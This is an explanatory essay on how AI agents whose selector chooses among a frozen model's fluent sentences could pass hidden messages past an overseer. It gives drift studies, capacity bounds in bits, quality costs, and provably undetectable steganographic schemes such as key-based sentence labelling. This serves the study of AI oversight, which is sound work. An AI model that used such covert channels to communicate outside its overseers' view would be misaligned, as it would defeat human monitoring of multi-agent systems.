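# Hidden messages in the choice among fluent candidate sentences

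## What it means to train the choice and not the writer

A language model that describes the same situation several times will usually produce several different sentences, all of which may read naturally. Some systems leave the language model unchanged and train a second, smaller program, called a selector (or a reranker in some papers), to choose which sentence to output. The sentences it chooses from are candidates, and a language model whose weights no longer change is a frozen model. A system that trains only the selector has a selection-only design.

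The design is appealing partly because people can still read what the agents write to each other. The receiver is the agent that acts on a message. The overseer, a person or program, also reads the message, and its goal is for the message to mean only what it says. But the choice of sentence can itself carry information. For example, two friends may agree before a party that a remark about the weather means "let's go home", and the host will hear only a remark about the weather. A hidden channel is any way for a message to convey to the receiver something that an ordinary reader cannot get from it. Steganography is the old craft of hiding messages in innocent-looking material, and choosing among innocent sentences is one branch of it.

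The reason to train a selector instead of training the writer directly is that reward tends to change a writer's language.

### How reward pulls agents away from ordinary language

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a sender and a receiver are both rewarded when the receiver does the right thing. The reward doesn't depend on the dictionary meaning of the sender's words. If the sender uses the wrong word and the receiver still acts correctly, they get the same reward as for the right word, so an accident early in training can become a habit for both. The reward also does little to enforce grammar, since an article or a full stop rarely changes what the receiver does. A vast number of other codes would get the same reward as English, so the reward doesn't favour English.

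*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures the effect in a translation game. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations, so the first agent was writing real English when the game began. It then received more reward the more probability the second agent assigned to the correct German sentence, while the second went on learning from the German answers. No part of the reward was for writing real English. The paper scores both the English and the German translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how far a translation's word sequences overlap with a human reference.

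The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One message about an old man in a black jacket left out the word "man" and ended with "table" repeated six times, yet the second agent still put "mann" in its German. In one run the agents came to use "punk" for "child", a pairing absent from their training data. Of the 35 development examples whose reference contained "child", 15 had "punk" in the message. The damage was greater for small grammatical words than for nouns, as one would expect if training rewarded only the useful content.

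The same experiment has an important control for selection-only designs. When Lee and colleagues kept the first agent fixed and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.37. About three quarters of the improvement therefore didn't require changing the English.

Lee and colleagues also tried to keep the messages from drifting away from normal English. Adding a bonus for sentences to which a separate language model gave high probability brought the English score back to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on that model's training text. Messages trained with this bonus alone were slightly more probable as English than messages trained with a further bonus for matching a picture, but they were worse translations. A fluent message can also have entirely the wrong meaning and still pass an overseer who checks only the grammar, as in Lee and colleagues' invented case where "democracy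 is a political system" serves as the message for two elephants and a lion.

The problem has not gone away with larger models, though the recent evidence mostly concerns the reasoning a model writes for itself rather than messages between agents. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved that training that rewards only a correct final answer sets no upper limit on how far the written reasoning can move from human language, whereas training on fixed examples does. The proof concerns only what can happen, and they note that reward does not by itself cause drift. In their experiments on school mathematics, the reasoning of two of three small models was harder for outside models to follow after reward training than after training on examples. The exception was a model that could already solve much of the task. For the two that drifted, models from separate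 training runs also became less intelligible to one another, which suggests that each run drifted in a different direction.

Sullivan and Koller also proved the stronger result that, for any cap on drift, a looser cap permits a higher expected reward. This is compatible with the translation game, where the bonuses for good English also improved the German, to about 28. The theorem compares the best models that could exist under each cap, while the game's scores come from the models that training actually found. A search through a vocabulary of some 20,000 word pieces can easily do better when something keeps it close to English.

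A training run isn't always necessary, either. According to *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), explicit prompting can lead models that work with images and text to develop variants of language that outsiders struggle to interpret.

### Three ways for a message to drift

The general name for this is language drift. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides it into three kinds. Suppose a warehouse agent's message should be "The red box is on the top shelf."

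- **Structural drift** is the loss of fluency and grammar, as when the agent sends "box box red top top shelf".
- **Semantic drift** is a change in what the words literally refer to, as when it sends "The red ladder is on the top shelf" and the receiver fetches the box.
- **Pragmatic drift** is a growing gap between what a message means to the trained receiver and what a person takes it to mean, as when it sends the correct sentence, and the receiver has learned that mentioning the colour first means "and the supervisor is out".

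Any careful reader can spot the first of these messages, and anyone who looks at the shelf can spot the second. The last is good English and true, so neither check would catch it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the same possibility for agents trained together over many interactions. Their messages could stay grammatical while their working meaning depended on internal states that a human reader cannot recover from the text. The paper presents this as possible in principle, not as something observed.

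### The selection-only design, step by step

The warehouse agent knows where the box is, and perhaps other things. A frozen model reads a description of this situation and writes N candidate sentences. The selector scores each candidate given the situation, and the scores are converted into probabilities. One candidate is sent to the receiver, which reads it and acts, and the result of that action determines the reward. Training then adjusts the selector so that picks that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations. It does not change the model that wrote the sentences. The receiver may be a fixed program or a person, or it may be learning at the same time.

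*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained to play Among Us, a game in which a crew must identify an impostor by discussion. These agents, too, are rewarded for a message's effect on its receivers, in this case how far it shifts the other crewmates' beliefs towards the true impostor. But the reward changes the language model that composes the message, whereas in a selection-only design it could change only which of several ready-made messages is sent.

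How much protection this gives depends partly on the number of candidates. Suppose the frozen model writes N candidates independently, and writes a particular sentence with probability p each time. The selector can send that sentence only if it is on the list, so the probability of sending it is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np. If all N candidates happen to be that sentence, the selector has to send it, so the probability is also at least p^N, and selection cannot entirely eliminate the sentence if p > 0. With twenty candidates, a piece of gibberish that the frozen model writes once in a million attempts can go out at most about twenty times in a million messages, however much reward it would earn.

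The design nearly rules out structural drift, provided the frozen model writes well. It protects less well against semantic drift. The frozen model's use of words cannot change, but every such model sometimes writes a sentence that does not fit the situation, and a selector can learn to prefer those sentences. Lazaridou and colleagues saw a mild case of this in a 2020 experiment on describing pictures, where one trained selector sometimes sent captions with "tree" in place of "ground". Checking that every candidate is true would remove this weakness.

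Freezing the writer and training only the selector does nothing to prevent pragmatic drift, because what a sentence means to a receiver depends on what the receiver has learned to do on reading it. If two candidates are both true and fluent, and the selector comes to send one when the supervisor is in and the other when the supervisor is out, a receiver that is still learning can learn to tell from the sentence whether the supervisor is in.

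### Agents that play Werewolf

Researchers have tested systems of this kind on more than toy problems. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used one to play Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles. Two of the seven players are secretly Werewolves, who kill a player each night. The other five try to find the Werewolves by talking and then voting a player out. These five include a Seer, who can check one player's identity each night, and a Doctor, who can protect someone.

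When it is an agent's turn to speak, a language model (OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo), whose weights never change, writes three candidate statements one after another and is told to make each strategically different from the earlier ones. In one example from the paper, a Werewolf can claim to be the Seer and accuse player 1, cast doubt on players 2 and 3, or say that it would rather listen for now. A small neural network compares the situation with the three candidates and gives each a probability. The network's reward is mainly 100 points for winning and minus 100 for losing, with smaller amounts for events such as a vote against a Werewolf.

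These candidates differ in content, so most of what the selector learns is open strategy, such as whether to lie and whom to blame. A hidden meaning would have to be conveyed in addition to that. The training setup would help one form in some ways, because four of the seven players in each training game use the same current policy, they learn together, and their reward depends mostly on which side wins. But the other three players come from a varied pool of older versions and prompted characters, which rewards statements that strangers understand. One policy also plays both sides, so a Werewolf could in principle read the villagers' private code as easily as a villager could.

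Xu and colleagues did not test for hidden messages, and their win rates are only indirect evidence. At a table with six copies of the agent, a seventh copy won 30% of its games on the villagers' side, and human players in the same seat won 28%. If the copies had relied heavily on a private code, the humans would probably have done clearly worse. But the uncertainty on the human figure is 6 points, and a code could exist without adding many wins. Selecting statements also seems to have added few wins. When the language model wrote just one statement and the selector handled only votes and night actions, the villagers' win rate fell from 30% to 28% and the Werewolves' from 70% to 66%, both within the reported error.

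A year later, much of the same group began training the language model instead of keeping it frozen. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game with Iterative Latent Space Policy Optimization*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argued that a fixed model limits the statements an agent can consider, so even a perfect selector can only choose among the strategies the model proposes. Their system groups similar statements into a handful of clusters, solves a simplified version of the game in which each statement is represented only by its cluster, fine-tunes the language model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) towards the statements the solution favours, and then repeats the cycle. The new agent won 73% of its games as the Werewolves and 27% as the villagers, compared with 69% and 25% for the older design, but the error margins were again wider than the gaps.

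This change matters to an overseer because reward now shapes the writer, if indirectly, and the arithmetic that kept gibberish rare no longer applies. The simplified game also removes a statement's words, so any influence the statement has there comes from how the other trained players respond to its cluster. A convention, a shared habit that gives a message a meaning beyond its literal content, could plausibly form there. We don't know whether one did, because the 2025 paper doesn't test for hidden messages either.

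### Four sentences about the weather

A toy case isolates the thing such a test would have to look for. A frozen model has written four sentences about this morning's weather, every one of them true:

1. It rained before dawn.
2. The wind is from the west.
3. It is colder than yesterday.
4. The clouds should clear by evening.

The selector knows two facts unrelated to the weather or to each other, such as whether a rival company's bid is above a million dollars and whether it is all in cash. The receiver has learned that the first sentence means "00", the second "01", the third "10" and the last "11". Each digit is one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One remark about clouds therefore passes on two bits about the bid, the most that a choice among four sentences can carry (the limit for N candidates is log2 N bits). An overseer who checks the sentence's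 grammar and whether it matches the weather will find nothing wrong.

The sender and receiver might also share a key, a secret list that reshuffles the four meanings every day. An overseer who had worked out Monday's code would then have to start again on Tuesday.

The example is simpler than any real system. A frozen model would write new sentences each time, and the receiver would normally see only the selected sentence, so the code would have to depend on a recognisable feature of that sentence, such as its topic, length or first word. More importantly, the example assumes that the receiver knows the code. It shows that a choice can carry a message, which is a question for mathematics and engineering, but it gives no reason to think that training would find such a code unprompted. The selector and receiver would have to happen to learn the same code through reward alone, and we can learn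 how often this occurs only from experiments on trained pairs or close study of how they play.

Whether anyone can stop a hidden message depends on which feature of the sentence carries the code. Suppose a second model rewrites each message before the receiver sees it, changing "The wind is from the west" to "There's a westerly wind today". This destroys a code based on the first word, but if the code is based on the topic, the receiver can still read "01".

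## How many bits a choice can carry

The choice among four weather sentences carried two bits because the two hidden facts were as unpredictable as possible and the receiver knew in advance which four sentences to expect. Most real cases don't meet one or both of these conditions. Entropy and mutual information, two quantities from information theory, let us calculate how much a choice can carry in those cases.

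### Measuring what a receiver learns

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. An outcome with probability p counts as log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so an outcome with probability 1/2 counts as one bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 as three. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise over all the outcomes:

H = sum of p × log2(1/p)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If a warehouse supervisor is out one day in ten, whether the supervisor is out today has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the answer is usually no. With N possible outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, and it then equals log2 N.

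Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another. Let S be the secret fact and M the message, and let H(S|M) be the entropy of the secret that remains, on average, once the receiver has read the message. The mutual information is the reduction:

I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S|M)

The mutual information ranges from zero, if the message is unrelated to whether the supervisor is out, to the full 0.47 bits, if the message always reveals it. Most leaks would fall in between. Suppose the supervisor is equally likely to be in or out, and the selector sends a sentence that mentions the colour first in 55% of cases when the supervisor is out and 45% when the supervisor is in. One message then carries about 0.007 bits about whether the supervisor is out.

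These figures assume a receiver who knows the selector's habits perfectly. A receiver that is still learning them will get less.

### When the receiver knows the whole list

Suppose the receiver knows all N candidates and their order, but not which one the selector picks. The receiver could know this by running the same frozen model on the same description with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's "random" draws. Let C be the list and K the position of the selector's pick. The limit follows in three steps.

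1. Given the list, the position determines the sentence. The sentence therefore can't tell the receiver more about the secret than the position would: I(S; M|C) ≤ I(S; K|C).
2. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so I(S; K|C) = H(K|C) − H(K|C, S). The term after the minus sign is an entropy, which is never negative, so I(S; K|C) ≤ H(K|C).
3. The position has at most N possible values, so H(K|C) ≤ log2 N.

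A choice among N candidates gives the receiver at most log2 N bits, which is 2 bits for four candidates and 4.32 for twenty. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this as a lemma on "selection bits" in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They apply it to researchers who train a model several times and then use the correct answers to pick one of the runs. Picking a run this way lets some information about those answers into the result, at most three bits with eight runs. The proof doesn't depend on the candidates being training runs, so the result holds for any choice from a list.

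The proof covers only the information that the choice adds. If the description given to the frozen model mentions that the supervisor is out, any candidate the selector picks may reveal this. From here on, the selector may have access to the secret, but the frozen model does not.

Mao and colleagues also warn that a few bits can have a large effect, since a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one. Likewise, whether a rival's bid is above a million dollars is a secret of at most one bit, but it could decide who wins the contract.

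### When the receiver sees only the sentence

A receiver who doesn't know the list has to recognise the hidden meaning from the sentence alone. One simple code divides everything the frozen model might write into two halves of equal probability, one meaning "0" and the other "1". The selector sends a candidate from the correct half if there is one. With four candidates, the chance that all of them fall in the wrong half is 1 in 16, and the receiver then reads the wrong bit. These errors reduce the average information per message from one bit to 0.66 bits.

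To find the most that any code could carry, compare the text that the selector sends with the text that the frozen model writes. Let P(m) be the probability that the frozen model writes sentence m on a single draw, and Q_s(m) the probability that the selector sends m when the secret is s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is the average of ln(Q_s(m)/P(m)) over the sentences sent:

D(Q_s‖P) = sum of Q_s(m) × ln(Q_s(m)/P(m))

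It is zero if selection leaves the probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise. Using the natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The information can't exceed the average divergence. Let Q be the mixture of all the Q_s, weighted by how likely each secret is. This is the text as it looks to someone who doesn't know the secret. The mutual information equals the average divergence of Q_s from this mixture. Since ln(Q_s/Q) = ln(Q_s/P) − ln(Q/P), averaging gives:

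I(S; M) = average of D(Q_s‖P) − D(Q‖P)

The last term is never negative, so I(S; M) is at most the average of D(Q_s‖P). This step requires the frozen model to draw its candidates independently of the secret, because otherwise P would vary with s.

It remains to find how large D(Q_s‖P) can be. Suppose that, for a given secret, the selector ranks all possible sentences and sends the candidate with the highest rank. Give each sentence a percentile v between 0 and 1, the share of the frozen model's text that ranks below it. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N independent draws lands below v only if all N do, which has probability v^N. Its probability density is therefore N × v^(N−1), compared with 1 for a single draw, and the divergence is:

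D = ∫ N v^(N−1) × ln(N v^(N−1)) dv = ln N + (N−1) × ∫ N v^(N−1) ln v dv = ln N − (N−1)/N

The integrals run from 0 to 1, and the last one equals −1/N. A sentence common enough to come up repeatedly takes up an interval of the scale instead of a point. Merging points this way cannot increase a divergence, so the formula then gives an upper limit.

This procedure is called best-of-n sampling, and engineers commonly use it to improve a model's answers by generating several and keeping the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which several earlier papers had treated as its exact value. Their theorem lets the score depend on the context as well as the answer, so the context can include a secret that the selector knows. Mroueh (2024), in *Information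 Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gave a more general proof and showed that the formula is exact when the scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score.

Instead of ranking sentences, a selector might compare the candidates with one another or choose partly at random. The factor of N that kept gibberish rare applies to any such rule, as Block and Polyanskiy (2023) found for independent draws in general in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*. This gives every selector a looser limit of ln N nats, but the tighter limit also holds for every selector. If each draw from the frozen model has probability p of falling in a set of sentences, the selector can send a sentence from that set with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, just as for a single sentence. Ranking the candidates and sending the top one reaches this maximum for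 every top-ranked set at once, so no other rule can concentrate the text more or produce a larger divergence. Randomising the choice lowers the limit, and the divergence falls to zero as the choice becomes uniform, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) confirms for one common rule.

| Candidates | Most bits if the receiver knows the list | Most bits if the receiver sees only the sentence |
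|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 |

If the receiver doesn't know the list, the limit falls by less than 1.44 bits, however long the list is. The reduction is more than half of the full limit for four candidates, but only about a fifth for a hundred. A shared key raises the limit for this receiver only if it helps them work out what the frozen model drew.

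In principle, a code can reach the limit by giving each of a very large number of secrets its own ranking, arranged so that the sent text, averaged over the secrets, has the same distribution as the frozen model's. Simpler codes come fairly close. For example, sentences can be divided into eight equal groups, one for each value of a three-bit secret. With twenty candidates, the selector finds one in the correct group 93% of the time, and a message carries about 2.44 bits.

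### Candidates that are too alike

Identical candidates count as one option. If a list of twenty contains sixteen copies of one sentence and four other sentences, the selector has only five options. The limit for a receiver who knows the list then falls from 4.32 bits to log2 5, or 2.32 bits.

Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with only two possible outputs, each equally likely. The divergence never exceeds ln 2 nats, or one bit, however many times the model runs, while the formula ln n − (n−1)/n keeps growing. They saw something similar with Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Its answers to "What is the capital of France?" varied so little that the formula already gave far too high a value at about twenty draws.

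Exact repeats hardly matter for longer, more open-ended messages, where each possible output is improbable. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence of best-of-n by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. With twenty candidates and δ at one in a million, this is less than 0.001 nats.

Near-duplicates matter more, but how much depends on the receiver. A program that reads every character could attach different meanings to "The wind is from the west" and "The wind's from the west". For a receiver that responds only to the topic, they are the same message, so the limit is the logarithm of the number of topics on the list, not of the number of sentences. A designer could reduce the capacity by having a filter merge candidates that say nearly the same thing, but the selector would also have fewer options for its legitimate job.

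The Werewolf agent is at the other extreme. Its three statements are deliberately different, so a choice among them can carry up to 1.58 bits. The tighter limit for a receiver without the list doesn't strictly apply, because the model doesn't write the three statements independently. The log2 N limit still applies as long as the statements don't depend on the secret.

### Small leaks add up

The limits so far apply to a single message, but agents may exchange thousands. If each message can carry at most 0.92 bits, a thousand messages can carry at most about 920 bits, enough for 115 characters of ordinary computer text at 8 bits each.

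A receiver can read even a very weak habit if the secret stays the same across messages. The slight preference for mentioning the colour first carried only 0.007 bits per message, but a receiver who counts which form is more common will guess the secret correctly about 84% of the time after 100 independent messages and nearly 99% of the time after 500. An overseer who looks at one message, or even twenty, would have little chance of noticing the preference.

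The number of bits a selector can convey also depends on how often it chooses. Beirami and colleagues proved that when a system selects block by block, generating several continuations and keeping the best before moving on, the divergence limits for the blocks add up. A selector that picks each of ten sentences from twenty candidates can convey up to 29.5 bits, compared with 2.95 for one that picks a whole ten-sentence message from a list of twenty. Each extra bit roughly doubles the number of candidates needed, so a selector of whole messages would need a list of about two billion to convey 29.5 bits.

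Adding up bits is harder in a real conversation, where the receiver's replies can change what the sender later knows. Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, showed that the usual model of a noisy channel fails when secrets and visible outputs influence each other in this way. If the receiver tells the supervisor to go home, later messages may match the supervisor's absence partly because the receiver caused it. Alvim instead uses directed information, which counts only what flows from the sender's side to the receiver's.

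### What a hidden bit costs in quality

A selector that uses its choice to send a secret can't always pick the best sentence. The loss in quality is easy to calculate if the scores follow a normal distribution. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the best of twenty independent scores averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of five 1.16.

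Suppose the receiver knows the list of twenty. The sender and receiver agree that any of the first ten candidates means "0" and any of the last ten means "1", and the selector sends the best of the correct ten. The average quality drops from 1.87 to 1.54, a drop of 0.33 standard deviations. For two bits, they divide the list into four groups of five, and the total drop is 0.70 standard deviations.

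If the receiver also knows how the candidates rank, the selector could send the same bits with a smaller loss in score. It would send the best candidate for "0" and the second best for "1". In the table of *Expected values of normal order statistics*, the second best of twenty averages 1.41, so the average loss for one bit falls to 0.23. Using the top four candidates to send two bits gives an average loss of 0.54.

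If the receiver doesn't have the list, the groups must be defined by kind of sentence instead of position, so the number of candidates in the correct group varies by chance. Having too few candidates in that group hurts more than having extra helps, which raises the average losses to about 0.35 and 0.77. The receiver also makes occasional errors, so the two-bit code carries only 1.96 bits.

| What the receiver knows | Cost of one hidden bit | Cost of two hidden bits |
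|---|---|---|
| The list and its ranking | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| The list and its order | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Only the sentence sent | 0.35 | 0.77 |

*Costs in standard deviations of quality, for twenty candidates.*

A better code couldn't improve the bottom row by much. Rearranging the equation for I(S; M) above shows that the hidden information plus D(Q‖P), the divergence of the overall text, is at most ln N − (N−1)/N. Hiding more information therefore leaves less divergence available for improving quality. Mroueh proved that, for normally distributed scores, the average gain in quality is at most the square root of twice the divergence, in standard deviations. With twenty candidates, the limit on the sum is 2.05 nats. Hiding one bit uses 0.69 of it, which leaves room for a gain of at most 1.64, and hiding two bits leaves room for at most 1.15. For a receiver without the list, hiding one bit therefore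 lowers quality by at least 0.22, and hiding two bits lowers it by at least 0.72.

These losses in quality depend on the assumptions that the scores are independent and normally distributed, that the secret bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, that a sentence's group is unrelated to its quality, and that the selector would always have sent the best candidate if there were no secret. The normal distribution is the easiest assumption to drop, because Beirami and colleagues showed that for any distribution, the best of n draws beats a fresh draw with probability at most n/(n+1), and exactly n/(n+1) if there are no ties. In the version with ordered groups, hiding one bit reduces this win rate from 95.2% to 90.9%, and hiding two bits reduces it to 83.3%.

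Ties are a more serious problem. If the reward depends only on whether the receiver fetches the correct box, many candidates may be equally good, and the selector can choose among them without lowering the reward. Longer lists also reduce the score lost by hiding a message. The best of a hundred candidates scores 2.51 on average, and the best of fifty scores 2.25, so hiding one bit lowers the average score by only 0.26. For other list lengths n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the average best score as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4.

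If the training reward includes sentence quality, it favours a hidden code only when the receiver's extra knowledge raises the reward by more than the worse sentences lower it. A quality drop of a third of a standard deviation may be enough to discourage a code that helps only occasionally, but not one that often decides who wins.

### Room for a message is not a message

These limits are upper bounds, and a selector may convey far less. A selector that always sends the best of twenty candidates, scored without regard to the supervisor, can use the entire divergence budget of 2.95 bits and still tell the receiver nothing about the supervisor. If an overseer finds that the sent text differs from the frozen model's, the difference is therefore evidence of selection, which everyone expected, but not of a hidden message.

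Finding no difference is not reassuring either. The overseer sees the mixture Q, and a code can make Q match the frozen model's text exactly, including the overall frequencies of words and sentences, while each secret still produces its own pattern of choices. The whole budget then goes to the hidden message.

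## Proofs that a hidden choice can be undetectable

Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, an overseer who can't read a hidden message has no practical test for detecting it. This applies to cleverer tests as well as to checks of overall word and sentence frequencies. But the proofs concern a sender whose only job is to hide a message, and a selector has another job as well.

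### The prisoners and the warden

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons stated the problem in 1983 as a story. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every letter they exchange. If he finds anything that looks like a code, he will put both in solitary confinement. Encryption alone doesn't help, since a page of scrambled text shows that they have something to hide. They need steganography, which hides that a secret message exists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) still introduces the field with this story.

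Postal censors in the Second World War faced the same problem as the warden. According to *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002), the censors crossed out anything that looked like sensitive information, and often deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they carried a message.

In a selection-only design, the selector corresponds to Alice, the receiver to Bob, and the overseer to the warden. The frozen model supplies the ordinary letters.

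### What counts as undetectable

Hopper and colleagues turned the story into a precise definition. The warden faces a sender who is either writing ordinary letters or hiding messages in them. He may choose which messages the sender is to hide, and ask for as many letters as he has time to read. Then he guesses which kind of sender it is. His advantage is:

advantage = |P(he guesses "hiding" when the sender is hiding) − P(he guesses "hiding" when the sender is not)|

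A warden who guesses "hiding" for 52% of hiding senders and 50% of ordinary ones has an advantage of 0.02. The sender is secure if every efficient warden has a negligible advantage. A warden is efficient if his running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the key that Alice and Bob share. His advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any such power, so lengthening the key quickly makes detection impractical.

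Under this definition, the warden knows the sender's method and can draw as many ordinary letters as he likes for comparison. He lacks only the key and the answer to the question. Researchers now use the same definition for text from language models. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026), for example, the warden also knows which language model the sender uses.

Christian Cachin's stricter definition requires letters with and without a hidden message to have exactly the same probability distribution, so no amount of computing power would help the warden tell them apart. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) uses this definition.

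### What the theorem assumes

Hopper and colleagues proved that Alice can meet the first definition if she and Bob share a key, she can sample ordinary letters, and one-way functions exist. The letters must also be somewhat unpredictable, because if Alice had only one possible letter to send, she would have no choice to hide a message in.

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them. Hopper and colleagues argued that secure steganography is impossible without them. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate*, disproved this by constructing a sender that is secure even if one-way functions don't exist, though it runs too slowly to be practical.

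Hopper and colleagues worried most about the sampling assumption, which requires Alice to make several independent draws of what she might say next, each from the same point in the conversation. A person who has just written one letter can't easily write another as if the first had never existed, and a real warden could exploit this. A frozen language model, however, can run again on the same description with a new random seed. The assumption is therefore close to true for a selector, provided that the model's earlier candidates are left out of its input when it writes the next one.

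### Two draws and one hidden bit

*Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2009) analyses a version with at most two draws, which makes the principle easiest to see. The key determines whether each possible sentence is labelled 0 or 1. To send a hidden bit, the sender draws a sentence from the frozen model and sends it if its label matches the bit. Otherwise, the sender draws a second sentence and sends that one, whatever its label.

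Suppose the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of the draws. Then every sentence is sent with exactly its ordinary probability. To prove this, take any sentence with label 0, and let p be the probability that the frozen model writes it on one draw. Let q0 and q1 be the probabilities that a draw has label 0 or 1, so q0 + q1 = 1.

1. If the hidden bit is 0, the sender sends this sentence when it comes up first, or when the first draw has label 1 and this sentence comes up second. The probability is p + q1 × p.
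2. If the hidden bit is 1, the sender sends this sentence only when the first draw has label 0 and this sentence comes up second. The probability is q0 × p.
3. Each bit is equally likely, so the overall probability is ½ × (p + q1 × p + q0 × p) = ½ × 2p = p.

The same steps work for a sentence with label 1. The labels don't have to divide the sentences evenly, and the frozen model's probabilities can be anything.

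This also follows without algebra. A random bit matches the first sentence's label half the time, whatever that sentence is. The sender is in effect tossing a fair coin to choose between two ordinary sentences, so the one sent is also ordinary. Even an overseer who saw both sentences could not distinguish the choice from a fair coin toss.

In a real secret, a bit is usually more likely to have one value than the other. If the bit records whether the supervisor is out, and the supervisor is out one day in ten, it has the same value on the other nine. Alice and Bob can fix this by also sharing a list of random bits and flipping the secret bit whenever the next bit on the list is 1. The result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even to someone who knows whether the supervisor is out. This method is the one-time pad, an unbreakable form of encryption, and *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*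 treats it as the standard way to obtain random bits.

Kiayias and colleagues made the labelling random instead. They proved that if a fair coin toss decides each sentence's label, the output has exactly the same distribution as ordinary text, whichever bit is hidden. This follows from the proof above, because any labelling is as likely as the one with all its labels swapped, and swapping the labels has the same effect as swapping the bit. But the sender needs a new labelling for each message. If the sender reused one labelling and kept hiding a 0, sentences labelled 0 would appear too often.

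### From random labels to a short key

A truly random labelling needs one coin toss for every possible sentence, which is far too much to share. Hopper and colleagues instead used a pseudorandom function, which computes the labels from a short key. No efficient program can distinguish these labels from random ones. Such functions exist if one-way functions exist.

The security proof works by contradiction. Suppose an efficient warden could detect the hidden messages, and he reads letters from a sender whose labels are either truly random or pseudorandom. He would detect something when the labels are pseudorandom, but truly random labels make the letters exactly ordinary, leaving him nothing to detect. His answers would therefore distinguish pseudorandom labels from random ones, which no efficient program can do.

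In the first version of the 2002 paper, the sender kept drawing until a label matched or it reached a limit. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) recount in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that the analysis was flawed. Hopper and colleagues published a full version with a corrected construction.

Allowing more than two draws can change how often a sentence is sent. Suppose the frozen model writes one sentence 40% of the time and otherwise writes one of a huge number of rare sentences. Half of all random labellings give the common sentence the wrong label, and a sender who keeps drawing then never sends it. The other half give it the right label, along with about half of the rare sentences, so the sender sends it with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%. On average the sender uses it in 29% of messages instead of 40%, which a warden could discover by counting. Dedić and colleagues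 avoid this bias by tossing a new coin whenever a sentence comes up again.

### How often the receiver is right

The receiver knows the key, so it can look up the label of the sentence it receives. If the labels split the frozen model's text evenly, the first draw matches the hidden bit half the time. When the first draw doesn't match, the second does half the time. The receiver is therefore right with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

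For random labels, Kiayias and colleagues showed that the receiver is right with probability ½ plus a quarter of the probability that the two draws differ. This probability approaches ¾ when the frozen model rarely repeats itself. If the model always writes the same sentence, the receiver does no better than guessing.

A receiver who is right three times in four gets 0.19 bits per message. Any choice between two candidates can convey at most 0.28 bits to a receiver who sees only the sentence. If the sender repeats the bit over eleven messages, a majority vote among the labels is right about 97% of the time. The text remains undetectable as long as each message has its own labelling.

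### Each extra bit doubles the work

The sender can hide more than one bit in a message by using more labels, with 2^w labels for w bits. If the labels are equally common, each draw has the right label with probability 1/2^w, so the sender needs 2^w draws on average.

Dedić and colleagues proved that a secure and reliable sender needs at least about c × 2^w samples for each message that hides w bits. This limit applies when the method must work for any source of ordinary text and the sender has only samples from the source and a measure of its unpredictability. The constant c approaches 1/(2e), or about 0.18, as security and reliability approach perfection.

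The proof starts from the requirement that the sender send only sentences it has drawn from the source. If it writes a sentence itself, it can't be sure that the source would ever produce it, and the warden may detect the message. The receiver reads each sentence as one value of the secret, so N draws offer at most N of the 2^w possible values, and a random secret is among them with probability at most N/2^w.

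In a selection-only design, the first part holds automatically because a selector can't write its own sentences. The counting argument then applies however much the selector knows about the frozen model, as long as the candidates don't depend on the secret. With twenty candidates, a receiver who sees only the sentence can recover a random eight-bit secret at most 20/256 of the time, or about 7.8%. Dedić and colleagues point out that senders who know more about the source can be much more efficient, but a selector couldn't use that knowledge to produce a sentence that isn't on its list.

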